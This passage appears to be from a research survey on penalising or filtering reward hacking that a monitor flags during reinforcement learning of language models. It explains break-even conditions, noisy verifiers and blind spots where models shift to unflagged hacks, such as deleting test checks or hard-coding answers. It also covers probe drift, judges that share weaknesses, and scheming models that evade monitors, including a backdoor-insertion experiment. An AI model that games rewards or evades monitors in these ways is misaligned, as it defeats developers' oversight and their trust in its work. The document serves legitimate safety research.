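Each method had fifteen runs across the five monitors (perfect labels, the two simulated monitors, a probe and a judge). Hacking rose above 20% in four filtered runs and one penalised run. The two-choice model predicts a difference in this direction, but a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the method made no difference. One filtered run with the probe and two with the judge ended in hacking, and these are probably three of the four, so the results give very little evidence about filters whose errors are random.

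The single penalised breakout does not fit the break-even condition well. It happened with the 90% monitor described above, which meets the condition at a solve rate of 35%. None of the three runs with the 70% monitor broke out, although hacking should have increased expected reward there. With only three seeds, this could be luck. The untrained model also solves only about 20% of the training problems, which puts the 90% monitor at break-even at the start, so a few missed hacks could determine whether a run broke out.

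The length of the runs also matters. With the 70% monitor, the penalty cuts the difference in average reward from 1.95 to 0.75, about 38% of its original size. By the same rough timing estimate, hacking would emerge between steps 210 and 260, just after these runs stopped. A filter with the same monitor would cut the early push toward hacking to about 30%. So a penalty that falls short of break-even isn't necessarily better than a filter, at least while hacks are rare.

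The 2026 experiments are a better test because they used ten seeds and 400 steps. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy. More accurate monitors led to less hacking and better coding performance, as the condition predicts. The researchers conclude that performance after training was in line with the expected reward for hacking. They suggest that the size of this reward relative to the reward for an honest attempt may affect whether the model learns to solve problems or to hack all the time.

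The 90% and 70% monitors also did as well as the main probe and judge, or better, even where the real monitors were more accurate. The probe's result is less surprising because its gap was only 0.41 despite its 76% accuracy, almost the same as the 70% monitor's 0.40. But the judge's gap before training was 0.64, almost at the break-even point, so the judge should have comfortably beaten the 70% monitor if its errors had been random and its recall had held up.

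### Easier problems as a test

Hacking's head start depends on the solve rate $p$, so training on easier problems should reduce hacking with any monitor or none. In the unmonitored runs already described, hacking occurred in 60% of runs on the easiest problems and in all runs on the hardest. Wong and colleagues also found less hacking on easier problems when they penalised episodes flagged by the probe or the judge.

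The condition explains the monitored runs. At a penalty of 3, the required gap falls from 0.8 on the hardest problems (a solve rate of 20%) to 0.51 on the easiest (49%). The judge's initial gap of 0.64 is large enough for the easiest problems but too small for the hardest.

The condition explains the unmonitored runs less well. Without a penalty, the left-hand side is zero, so hacking increases expected reward whenever the solve rate is below 100%. Yet four in ten runs on the easiest set avoided hacking. Slower growth in hacking alone doesn't seem to explain this, because Wong and colleagues extended all the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps and the hacking rate barely changed.

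A likely explanation is that the solve rate rises during training. If all the honest answers to a problem are correct, a hack earns no more reward than they do and gets no advantage. On an easy set, many problems may reach this point before the model has produced enough successful hacks for hacking to become common. At the start, only about one answer in a thousand is a hack, and Shang and colleagues' result implies that such rare outputs have little influence on training at first. The outcome would then depend on whether the model learns to solve the problems before it learns to hack them. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the easy and hard sets differ in more than solve rate.

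Easier training problems also improved final performance, even among runs that hacked. In those runs, the final model solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems after training on the easiest set than on the hardest. A model that spends longer on honest solutions before hacking takes over ends up with more ability to solve problems, though it presumably also has more to lose.

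### What false alarms cost

At the start of training there are almost no hacks, so nearly every flag is a false alarm. In a batch of 256 episodes, the 90% monitor would flag about 26 innocent answers, the 70% monitor about 77, and the 50% monitor 128.

A filter removes the episodes that the monitor flags by mistake. If these false alarms are random, the remaining episodes are a fair sample, and the model still learns the right things from less data. The loss is greatest on hard problems. Suppose only one of sixteen answers to a problem is correct. With a false positive rate of 30%, the filter drops that answer 30% of the time, leaving a group of identical failures from which the model learns nothing. Wong and colleagues note that heavy filtering sharply increases the number of such groups, which further reduces the effective batch size.

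Under a penalty, false alarms add noise to the reward. Random penalties fall on correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so a correct answer still earns 3 more than a wrong one on average. But at a solve rate of 35%, the standard deviation is about 1.43 for the correctness reward and about 1.37 for random penalties of 3 on 30% of answers, so almost half the variance in a group's rewards is noise. GRPO divides by the total standard deviation, which shrinks the part of the advantage that reflects correctness by more than a quarter.

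Groups in which every answer fails are worse, because the flagged answers get negative advantages and the others get positive ones, even though all are equally wrong. The update then discourages whatever the flagged answers happened to contain, such as a variable name or a sensible way of setting up a loop. *Steering RL Training* suggests that at 70% accuracy the model starts to associate the penalty with innocent parts of its code. Random associations would cancel out over enough batches, but a few hundred steps may be too few.

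Both methods preserved coding performance better when the monitor was more accurate. In *Steering RL Training*, the correlation between a monitor's average accuracy during a run and the model's final performance was 0.83 for filtering and 0.75 for penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with filtering than with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). These figures combine real and simulated monitors, so they don't isolate the effect of random errors, but noise from penalties is a plausible reason for the difference.

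Accuracy had no significant relationship with the rate of hacking. Most runs either stayed almost free of hacking or reached rates of 40% to 60%, so there was little variation in between for accuracy to explain. A monitor can also suppress hacking even if it often flags innocent answers. The judge was right only about half the time during training but caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection, but significantly reduced coding performance.

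### Theory of noisy rewards

A separate line of research asks what happens when the reward itself comes from an unreliable verifier, such as an incomplete set of unit tests. The verifier can accept a wrong answer, which corresponds to a monitor missing a hack, or reject a right one, which corresponds to a false alarm. (Papers on verifiers call the first of these a false positive, the opposite of the usage for monitors.)

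Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for GRPO with random errors of this kind. If $x$ is the share of bad answers to a prompt, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

where $\tau$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $J$ is Youden's index, the same gap as in the break-even condition. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, training has no systematic effect. The size of $J$ affects only the speed, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate".

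This supports using the gap instead of accuracy, but the threshold is different. Here the verifier's verdict is the whole reward, so any positive gap is enough. In the coding task, a hack already earns full marks from the grader, and the penalty has to outweigh the advantage this gives it over an honest attempt. That raises the threshold from zero to $R(1-p)/\lambda$. The two thresholds are equal only if honest attempts always succeed. A developer who applied the zero threshold to the coding task would wrongly expect the 70% monitor to be enough at a penalty of 3, where it fails the break-even condition.

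Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps and flipping the test verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. Each figure below is an average over five runs:

| Gap | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
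| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction clearly changes at zero. The two middle rows have the same gap, but accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. If this carries over to monitors, a missed hack does more harm than a false alarm, and a developer choosing between two thresholds with equal gaps should choose the one with higher recall. But the difference is only 1.4 percentage points in one small model, and the runs were too short to confirm that noisy training eventually catches up.

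In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on an easier task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. Randomly accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but had little effect on final performance.

Other experiments show limits to this tolerance. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, though not always. In one of those studies, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, even though the gap was still 0.4. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points,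 more than flipping up to 15% of whole groups did. A monitor's random errors fall on individual episodes, so the larger drop is more relevant.

KL regularisation can also turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss of performance. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that random errors shrink the learning signal while the pull towards the reference model stays the same, so training settles at a worse point. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that, with a KL term, neither good nor bad answers take over completely, and the model settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference model.

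For hacking, this could help the developer. The reference model almost never hacks, and a filter with 90% recall leaves only about a tenth of the push towards hacking, at least at first. A strong enough KL term might then keep hacking at a low level, even though the filter never reverses that push. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the KL term was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and did not stop the unmonitored runs from hacking. A stronger term would also hold back learning of the coding task.

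All these results depend on the errors staying random. Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the models began to write code with made-up output, and performance fell almost to zero. Neither a verifier's error rate before training nor its Youden's index could predict such outcomes, because the models learned to produce the answers that it misjudged.

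## When a whole kind of misbehaviour goes unflagged

Suppose a model hacks in four equally common ways. A monitor that misses a quarter of hacks at random has the same recall as one that misses every hack of one kind and catches all the others, but the two can lead to opposite results. Suppose also that a hack and a correct solution both earn 3, the developer subtracts 6 from every flagged episode, and neither monitor flags honest answers. An honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time, so it earns 1.05 on average.

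If the misses are random, a hack of any kind gets an average reward of 3 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5, which is less than an honest attempt gets. If the monitor always catches three kinds and never catches the fourth, the average over all hacks is still −1.5. But the caught kinds get −3 and the fourth kind gets 3, nearly three times as much as an honest attempt. Training therefore makes the fourth kind replace the others, and recall falls from 75% towards zero even though the monitor hasn't changed.

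The break-even condition for random errors now has to hold separately for every kind of hack that the model can learn to tell apart. For kind $j$, which the monitor catches with recall $t_j$, it becomes

$$(t_j - f)\,\lambda > R\,(1-p)$$

If $t_j$ is zero, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so no penalty is large enough. A larger penalty can make things worse if the monitor flags some honest attempts, because the penalty lowers their reward and leaves the unflagged hack's reward unchanged. A filter doesn't help either, because the fourth kind stays in the batch with its full reward.

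Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable if the model can produce the feature that causes it often enough for training to reinforce that feature. Across the 58 studies they survey, exploitability affects the outcome more than how often the error occurs. Some systematic errors depend on the prompt rather than the answer, and these tend to do less damage because a model can't choose its prompts. But if the model can recognise the prompts where the monitor fails, it could still learn to hack only on those.

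### One extra word

Ward and colleagues built several small environments with blind spots of this kind. In one, the model answers simple questions about household objects, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer receives a reward of 1.0. On colour questions, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" also adds 0.1 to the reward, up to 0.3, though these words don't improve the answer. The monitor flags answers that contain any of the last three words, but not answers whose only extra word is "indeed".

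| Answer | Reward | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes |

Without a monitor, the model came to use both "indeed" and "actually" often. With a penalty on flagged answers, it settled on "indeed" and used it consistently.

The advantages show how this happens. Take a group of eight correct answers, of which five are plain, two contain "actually" and one contains "indeed". Ward and colleagues used a penalty of 10 in this environment. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

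| | Plain | "Actually" | "Indeed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Filter | −0.02 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Penalty of 10 | +2.46 | −7.44 | +2.56 |

At first, the penalty mostly pushes the model away from "actually" and favours plain answers almost as much as answers with "indeed". But once the flagged words have disappeared, correct answers differ in reward only by the 0.1 bonus. In a group of seven plain answers and one with "indeed", the advantages after dividing by the standard deviation are about −0.4 and +2.6, and they would be the same if "indeed" earned 3 instead of 0.1. Even a tiny reward for an unflagged hack can therefore produce as large an update as a much bigger reward would.

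The filter favours "indeed" from the start. It never directly lowers the probability of "actually", but as "indeed" becomes more likely, the other wordings must become less likely.

### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues ran the same comparison in six environments with SmolLM2-135M, a model with only 135 million parameters. In each environment, half the prompts offer no reward for the hack, and the model can learn to recognise them. From the paper's figures for hacking before training, one can also work out the monitor's initial recall:

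| Task | Hack | What the monitor misses | Initial recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Repeats with other words in between | about 33% |
| Add two numbers | Add "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | These words without "indeed" | 81% |
| Sort a list | Copy it unsorted | Copies with something between the entries, such as commas | 30% |
| Answer a question about an object | Add the same four words | "Indeed" on its own | 20% |
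| Name a city's country | Add the same four words | These words without "indeed" | 59% |
| Answer a question from a boss or a curious student | Add flattering words | Flattery without "beautiful" | 33% |

Both the filter and the penalty nearly eliminated the forms of hacking that the monitors could flag, but the models still hacked at high rates in ways the monitors could not flag. The monitors' initial recall ranged from 20% to 81%, so high initial recall gave little protection.

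These runs also had a KL coefficient of 0.05, fifty times the value in Wong and colleagues' coding runs, but that was not enough to suppress the undetectable hacks. Even when prompts without the loophole supplied half the samples, the penalty failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six environments.

Ward and colleagues then lowered the monitor's recall on the detectable forms, so that it flagged each one with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. They fixed the penalty at 2 and did not repeat the test with filtering. The blind spot remained throughout, so these monitors had both random and systematic misses. At every setting, penalised models hacked more than models trained with gradient routing, the paper's own method, so even perfect recall on the detectable forms did not eliminate hacking.

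At low recall, the detectable forms can also go back to earning more reward than they lose in penalties. In the repeated-phrase task, a hack can earn up to 1.0, but the expected penalty at 25% recall is only 0.5, so a model that repeats the phrase often enough gains reward overall. In the banana task, a single flagged word earns 0.1 and loses 0.2 on average even at 10% recall, so it should still reduce the total reward.

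### Countdown-Code

A larger experiment used the environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a number puzzle. The model gets a few numbers and a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number exactly once (here, 44 + 19 + 35). It also gets two Python files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the expression, and one with a function that tests the answer. The model returns both files and earns the reward if its solution passes the test function it returned.

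The model can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears exactly once, or changing the numbers or the target to make the puzzle easier. Because the true answer is easy to check by arithmetic, researchers can measure every kind of hack exactly while keeping that information out of training.

Only two of the eight ordinary models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with reinforcement learning discovered these hacks on their own. The other six improved at the puzzle. Hacking became much more common when supervised fine-tuning preceded reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, around 1.2% of which contained hacks.

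Ward and colleagues used the same warm-up on Qwen3-8B, then trained it for 200 steps with a monitor that flagged every always-passing test and nothing else. Before those steps, the model hacked in 4.7% of episodes. Always-passing tests accounted for 2.0%, removing the number check for 1.6%, changing the puzzle for 0.8% and other hacks for 0.4%. The monitor's recall was therefore about 43%.

Without a monitor, always-passing tests appeared in most episodes, and two of the three runs collapsed. With the penalty, this hack disappeared, but the model removed the number check in about 26% of episodes instead. Penalties of different sizes gave similar results, as the break-even condition predicts for a kind of hack that the monitor never flags.

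The penalty appears to have caused the switch. When gradient routing left the flagged hack's reward in place during training, the unflagged kinds did not spread. An always-passing test already earns full reward, so removing the number check as well adds little. The harder hack became worth learning once the penalty removed the reward for the easy one.

Ward and colleagues didn't test filtering in this environment. A filter would also stop reinforcing always-passing tests and leave the unflagged hacks with their full reward, so the model would probably make a similar switch, though perhaps more slowly.

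The penalised model also hacked more on other coding tasks. Ward and colleagues tested it on versions of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and LeetCode that let the model edit the tests. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained each kind of hack, adding up the kinds that the training monitor would have missed:

| Model | HumanEval: always-passing tests | HumanEval: other hacks | LeetCode: always-passing tests | LeetCode: other hacks |
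|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Trained with no monitor | 26.3 | 2.9 | 19.2 | 43.7 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 38.9 |

The penalty kept the flagged hack rare on tasks the model had never trained on, but other hacks became more common than before training. On LeetCode, most of these were solutions that hard-coded the expected answers, which isn't possible in the number puzzle. The figures are imprecise because each method had only three runs, and the standard error for hard-coding on LeetCode was about ten percentage points.

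How far these results apply elsewhere is uncertain, because Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail. In the small environments, they adjusted the conditions until unmonitored training produced many detectable hacks and penalties failed to suppress the undetectable ones. Their experiments show that a blind spot can make penalties fail, but not how often this happens in practice. The monitors were simple rules, whereas a language-model judge might catch some hacks of a given kind and miss others. The reinforcement learning tasks also required only a single answer rather than a series of actions.

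### What the developer can see

A developer in this situation knows the reward and the rate of flagged episodes, but not the rate of unflagged hacks. Ward and colleagues simulated the developer's choice of model by scoring each one on its reward minus twice its flagged rate. Among the models trained without gradient routing, a penalised model scored highest. It had a high reward and no flagged hacks, but it hacked in 28% of episodes. These unflagged hacks raised its score because each counted as a solved puzzle.

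Collecting more of the same data would not help. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a training record can't reveal which rewarded answers are wrong if the reward is its only evidence of correctness, even if it contains every prompt, answer, probability and gradient. Training would produce the same record whether a set of rewarded answers was all correct or included some hacks, so any detector that relies on this record alone would raise alarms equally often in both cases. The proof concerns a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer, but the same reasoning applies to a reward that includes a fixed monitor's penalties.

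Moya and colleagues also show why rising reward can hide the problem. A correct answer and an unflagged hack earn the same reward, so reward rises when either becomes more common. Hacks become more common relative to correct answers if the updates that make the model succeed more often also happen to favour hacking.

A simple way around the limit in the proof is to use information from outside the training record, such as a person's judgement of a few episodes. If 28% of episodes contain a hack, a person who checks ten at random has only about a 4% chance of seeing none. This works only if the person recognises the hack. A deleted line in a test function is easy to spot, but a person might miss other unflagged behaviour for the same reason the monitor did.

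### Which blind spots a model learns to use

A monitor may have many blind spots that never matter. Egashira and colleagues investigated what makes a blind spot matter by changing the word that made their arithmetic checker accept any answer. "Python" had ruined performance, but with "Certainly" the models mostly added the word to the start of an otherwise sensible answer. Performance still levelled off at 64% instead of 86%, because every answer with the word earned full reward, even if it was wrong.

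They then tried many different three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average, measured by their average true advantage. Common phrases caused collapse if they went with bad answers, and made performance level off if they went with good ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers usually disappeared before the model could exploit them, but those that went with good answers could still spread along with the correct behaviour.

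The Countdown-Code result fits this pattern. Removing the number check was twice as common at the start as changing the puzzle, and it was the hack that spread. The model must still find an expression that reaches the target, so this hack may also have become easier as the model improved at the real task. This is only one case, and Egashira and colleagues worked with planted phrases and a much simpler task.

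False alarms can also follow a pattern. In another experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and, after a delay, went on improving at arithmetic. A monitor that penalises a recognisable kind of innocent answer would push the model towards another kind. The shift may do little harm if the alternative is just as good.

### The selection argument

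The same problem is more serious when the misbehaviour is scheming, where a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developer. The blog post *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* treats training as selecting among the models a developer might end up with. Some are aligned, meaning here that they behave as intended and don't deceive. Others scheme in ways the monitor can detect, and the rest scheme in ways it can't.

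Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of being aligned, a 0.3 chance of being a detectable schemer and a 0.1 chance of being an undetectable one. If training rules out detectable schemers and favours neither of the other outcomes, their probabilities must be divided by 0.7 so that they sum to 1. This raises the chance of an aligned model to about 0.86, but it also raises the chance of an undetectable schemer to about 0.14. If an undetectable schemer is much more dangerous than one the developer can catch, the training may do more harm than good.

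The main reply is that training may generalise. By learning not to deceive in the cases that the monitor catches, a model may become more honest in others as well. The post represents this with a coefficient $R$ (unrelated to the reward $R$ above), which is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of an aligned model against an undetectable schemer. The chance of an undetectable schemer doesn't rise if

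$$R \ge 1 + \frac{P(\text{detectable schemer})}{P(\text{aligned})}$$

With the probabilities above, $R$ must be at least 1.5. This demanding condition is met exactly when the aligned group gains all the probability that the detectable schemers lose. The threshold rises with the share of detectable schemers. If they made up 60% of the possible models and aligned ones 30%, $R$ would have to be at least 3. The post concludes that developers should be more cautious about training against a monitor when it catches many different models, even though this gives them more examples to train on.

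The argument may also be too optimistic about what happens without generalisation. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, distinguishes discarding a model that fails a test from training it to pass. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models but only 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards models that fail and starts again with another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, the chance probably stays at 10%.

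The different assumptions have very different consequences for the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| What happens to the detectable schemers | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Undetectable schemer | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer does not train against the monitor | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| The developer discards them and starts again | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| They all learn to avoid detection | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
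| They all become aligned | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

Filtering episodes differs from discarding models because the same model keeps training and can still learn from the episodes the monitor missed. Discarding models also has limits. MacDermott acknowledges that if 1% of models are aligned and they pass the test twice as often as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Starting again also helps little if all the available training methods fail for the same reason.

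### Whether training generalises past the blind spot

Ward and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs offer some indirect evidence from reward hacking. Unflagged hacks made up about 2.8% of episodes at the start. If training had only removed the flagged hacks and left everything else in proportion, that share would have risen to about 2.9%. Instead it rose to more than 26%, because the task reward kept reinforcing the unflagged hacks. The model learned not to replace the test function but still deleted a check inside it. So the assumption that training favours neither remaining group is too optimistic when the unflagged misbehaviour also earns reward.

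Training against a monitor without a blind spot gave a more encouraging result. Khalifa and colleagues penalised every kind of tampering in Countdown-Code, which a developer can detect by comparing the returned files with the originals. They then tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other coding tasks, where it hacked mainly by hard-coding answers to visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, stronger penalties reduced the share of hacks from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Penalising tampering therefore also reduced a different kind of hack on other tasks. On HumanEval, however, the original model had hacked in only 3% of such cases, so the penalty prevented much of the increase caused by training but not all of it.

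The two Countdown-Code experiments are compatible if models learn whether cheating earns reward and apply that lesson to other tasks. When the detector caught every hack, cheating earned less reward, and hacking decreased on other tasks too. When it caught only one kind, the model still earned full reward for cheating in another way, and hacking spread to other tasks despite the penalty. This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different models and measured hacking differently.

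Protection can also carry over between more distant kinds of misbehaviour. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to exploit a reward and another to detect the exploitation. Applying it only to a bias towards long answers lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.2% reached by training on every kind of hack in the study. Applying it only to sycophancy shortened answers from 347 to 178 tokens. However, a detector for gaming code needed examples of that behaviour. A model may learn to flatter users and pad its answers for similar reasons, and cheating on a coding test may have less in common with either.

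If several monitors have different weaknesses, the blind spot they share may be too hard for a model to reach. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues this and cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden backdoors into code. The model used its written reasoning to plan subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the finished code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When training used both monitors, the model could no longer use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor. This shows that two monitors can be harder to evade together than separately, but not that the model became honest.

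Nobody can yet measure $R$ reliably for scheming. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests building several monitors whose errors are unrelated, training against some of them and testing with the others. Countdown-Code is a simple version of this test, since its arithmetic check reveals every hack that the training monitor misses. Scheming has no such check, and a reader of the post objected that today's monitors may share too many weaknesses for the test to work. The same reader warned that training against a monitor makes it useless for measurement, because a clean result may only mean that the model has learned what the monitor misses.

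## When the monitor gets worse as the model trains

A blind spot is an extreme case, in which the monitor never catches one kind of hack. More often, a monitor catches every kind some of the time, but some kinds more often than others. Its recall can still fall during training, for two reasons. First, the model's answers change as it learns the task, so the monitor soon has to judge answers unlike those the developer tested it on, which could raise or lower recall. Second, an unflagged hack earns more reward than a flagged one, so training shifts the model towards hacks that the monitor misses. Papers call this adaptation to the monitor "evasion", but it doesn't require the model to know that a monitor exists.

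A simplified calculation shows what determines the speed. Suppose all hacks earn the same reward before penalties, and the monitor flags kind $j$ with probability $t_j$. Recall, $\bar t$, is the average of $t_j$ over the hacks that the model currently produces. If each kind grows or shrinks in proportion to its average advantage, recall changes at the rate

$$\text{penalty: } \frac{d\bar t}{d\tau} = -\lambda \,\text{Var}(t), \qquad \text{filter: } \frac{d\bar t}{d\tau} = -a \,\text{Var}(t)$$

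where $\text{Var}(t)$ is the variance of $t_j$ across the current hacks and $a$ is the advantage of a hack that gets through the filter. If the monitor's misses are random, every kind has the same $t_j$, the variance is zero and recall stays where it was.

Suppose the monitor flags one kind of hack 90% of the time and another kind 50% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common at first. Recall starts at 70% and falls towards 50% as the second kind becomes more common. In the coding task, with a penalty of 3, a solve rate of 35% and no false alarms, break-even recall is 65%. The penalty would therefore discourage hacking at first, but hacking would become the better choice once recall fell below 65%, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

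In this example $a$ is at most 1.95, so a filter reduces recall more slowly than a penalty of 3 does. But a penalty that starts above break-even might make hacking very rare before recall has fallen far, which a filter can't do.

Penalties also change answers that contain no hack. If the monitor tends to flag some harmless habit, the model learns to avoid it and the false positive rate falls. The monitor's accuracy can therefore rise during training while its recall on hacks falls.

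Probes have a further problem because they read the model's activations, which change with every update. The same text may get one score at step 0 and another at step 300. Wong and colleagues measure this change as "representation drift". They score an answer using the activations of the model in training, then subtract the score the same answer gets using the original model's activations. Negative drift means the probe now scores identical text as less suspicious.

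### Plain penalties in the coding task

The 2026 coding runs used Qwen3-4B with ten seeds and 400 steps for each setting. The model answered without written reasoning, so the judges received only its answers. The main probe was trained on deception data. It read activations from the model being trained rather than from a frozen copy, which is probably how a developer would use a probe in a large run. The probe and the judge, Qwen3 235B, were each tested first with a plain penalty of 3 on every flagged answer.

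Wong and colleagues found that most of these runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained against the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, barely more than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than before. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, though they were no more accurate.

Adaptation is only part of the explanation. The probe was well short of break-even before training began, so hacking would have earned more reward than honest attempts even if the probe's recall had never changed. The judge started almost exactly at break-even, so a small loss of recall would have been enough for hacking to earn more.

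Wong and colleagues tracked how well the probe would have done with the original model's activations, which separates changes in the answers from changes in the activations. In all the probe penalty runs, the answers changed first. The model moved to hacks that the probe would have missed even before training, and the activations drifted only after hacking had become dominant. So drift did not cause the outbreaks, and preventing it would not necessarily have stopped them. A developer who examined only the final model could not tell which change came first and might blame the wrong one.

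The drift is still a concern because it occurred even though the probe affected training only through the reward. The update never used the probe's gradients, which would have shown directly how to lower its score. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary penalty is enough to produce drift, contrary to earlier work.

### A run that looked like a success

In one run, the penalty used the same probe with a low threshold, and the model never hacked. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them innocent. By step 400 it flagged almost none. A developer watching this run would have seen the false alarms go away by themselves.

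But Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a saved set of hacks from other runs. Its recall on that set had fallen from 89% before this training to 48% afterwards. The pressure to avoid false alarms had changed the activations in a way that also hid real hacks, although the model had produced none. If the model had started to hack later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

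This is a single run, but probes trained on hacks from the coding task itself showed something similar. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three unmonitored runs that had ended in hacking, then used it as a penalty in new runs. When they reused the same three seeds, so that the model saw the problems in the same order, there was no hacking and no drift. With seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1, about as much as with the deception probe (−0.24), which had failed to stop hacking.

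The comparison shows that a penalty can prevent hacking and still cause drift that damages the monitor. But a developer could hardly run a large training process several times just to build a probe for the final run.

### Judges that scored alike beforehand

Training changes the answers a judge reads but not the judge itself, which is a separate model. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that had done similarly well on a set of coding answers before training. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, and runs with those judges ended with less hacking and better coding. For example, before training, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 each had a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of about 4%, and their accuracy differed by less than one point. Models trained with a penalty from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with a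 penalty from Qwen3 235B.

A test before training can't reveal this difference, because it covers only the kinds of hack in the test set. Two judges can miss the same share of those and respond very differently to hacks that appear later. Four judges are too few to establish that capability explains the difference, and Wong and colleagues say the result needs more testing. Letting the judges reason before scoring didn't reliably help. It raised Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but lowered GLM 5.1's.

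Wong and colleagues also checked whether adaptation to one judge fooled others. They took the first three runs trained against Qwen3 235B and had the other three judges score the answers. The accuracy of all four judges had fallen by a similar amount. Some fall is to be expected, because hacks were more common in these runs than in the test set, and every judge is worse at recognising hacks than at recognising answers that aren't hacks. The table therefore includes the largest fall that the higher share of hacks could cause by itself, which would happen if every answer were a hack and the judge's recall were unchanged.

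| Judge | Accuracy before | Recall before | Largest fall from mixture alone | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | 86% | 67% | 18 points | 43 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 5 points | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 3 points | 34 points |

For Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the mixture explains very little of the fall, even at the favourable end of the confidence intervals (14 and 19 points). For GLM 5.1, the interval starts at 12 points, so the mixture alone might explain its fall. The judges evidently share weaknesses, so a developer who trains against one language model and holds out another for checking may have a weaker check than it seems. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might change this.

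### How much of the reward comes from the monitor

If weak penalties leave hacking profitable and strong ones encourage adaptation, a developer needs some way of measuring strength. Wong and colleagues propose monitor reward dominance, which compares the size of the average penalty with the size of the task reward over the first twenty steps:

$$\text{dominance} = \underset{\text{steps } 0\text{–}20}{\text{avg}} \left( \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|} \right)$$

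In the coding task, $r_{\text{format}}$ is the reward for code that compiles and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward for a correct solution. Their sum averages about 1.1 at the starting solve rate. The model hardly ever hacks in the first twenty steps, so almost all the penalties are false alarms. Dominance is therefore roughly the penalty times the false positive rate, divided by 1.1.

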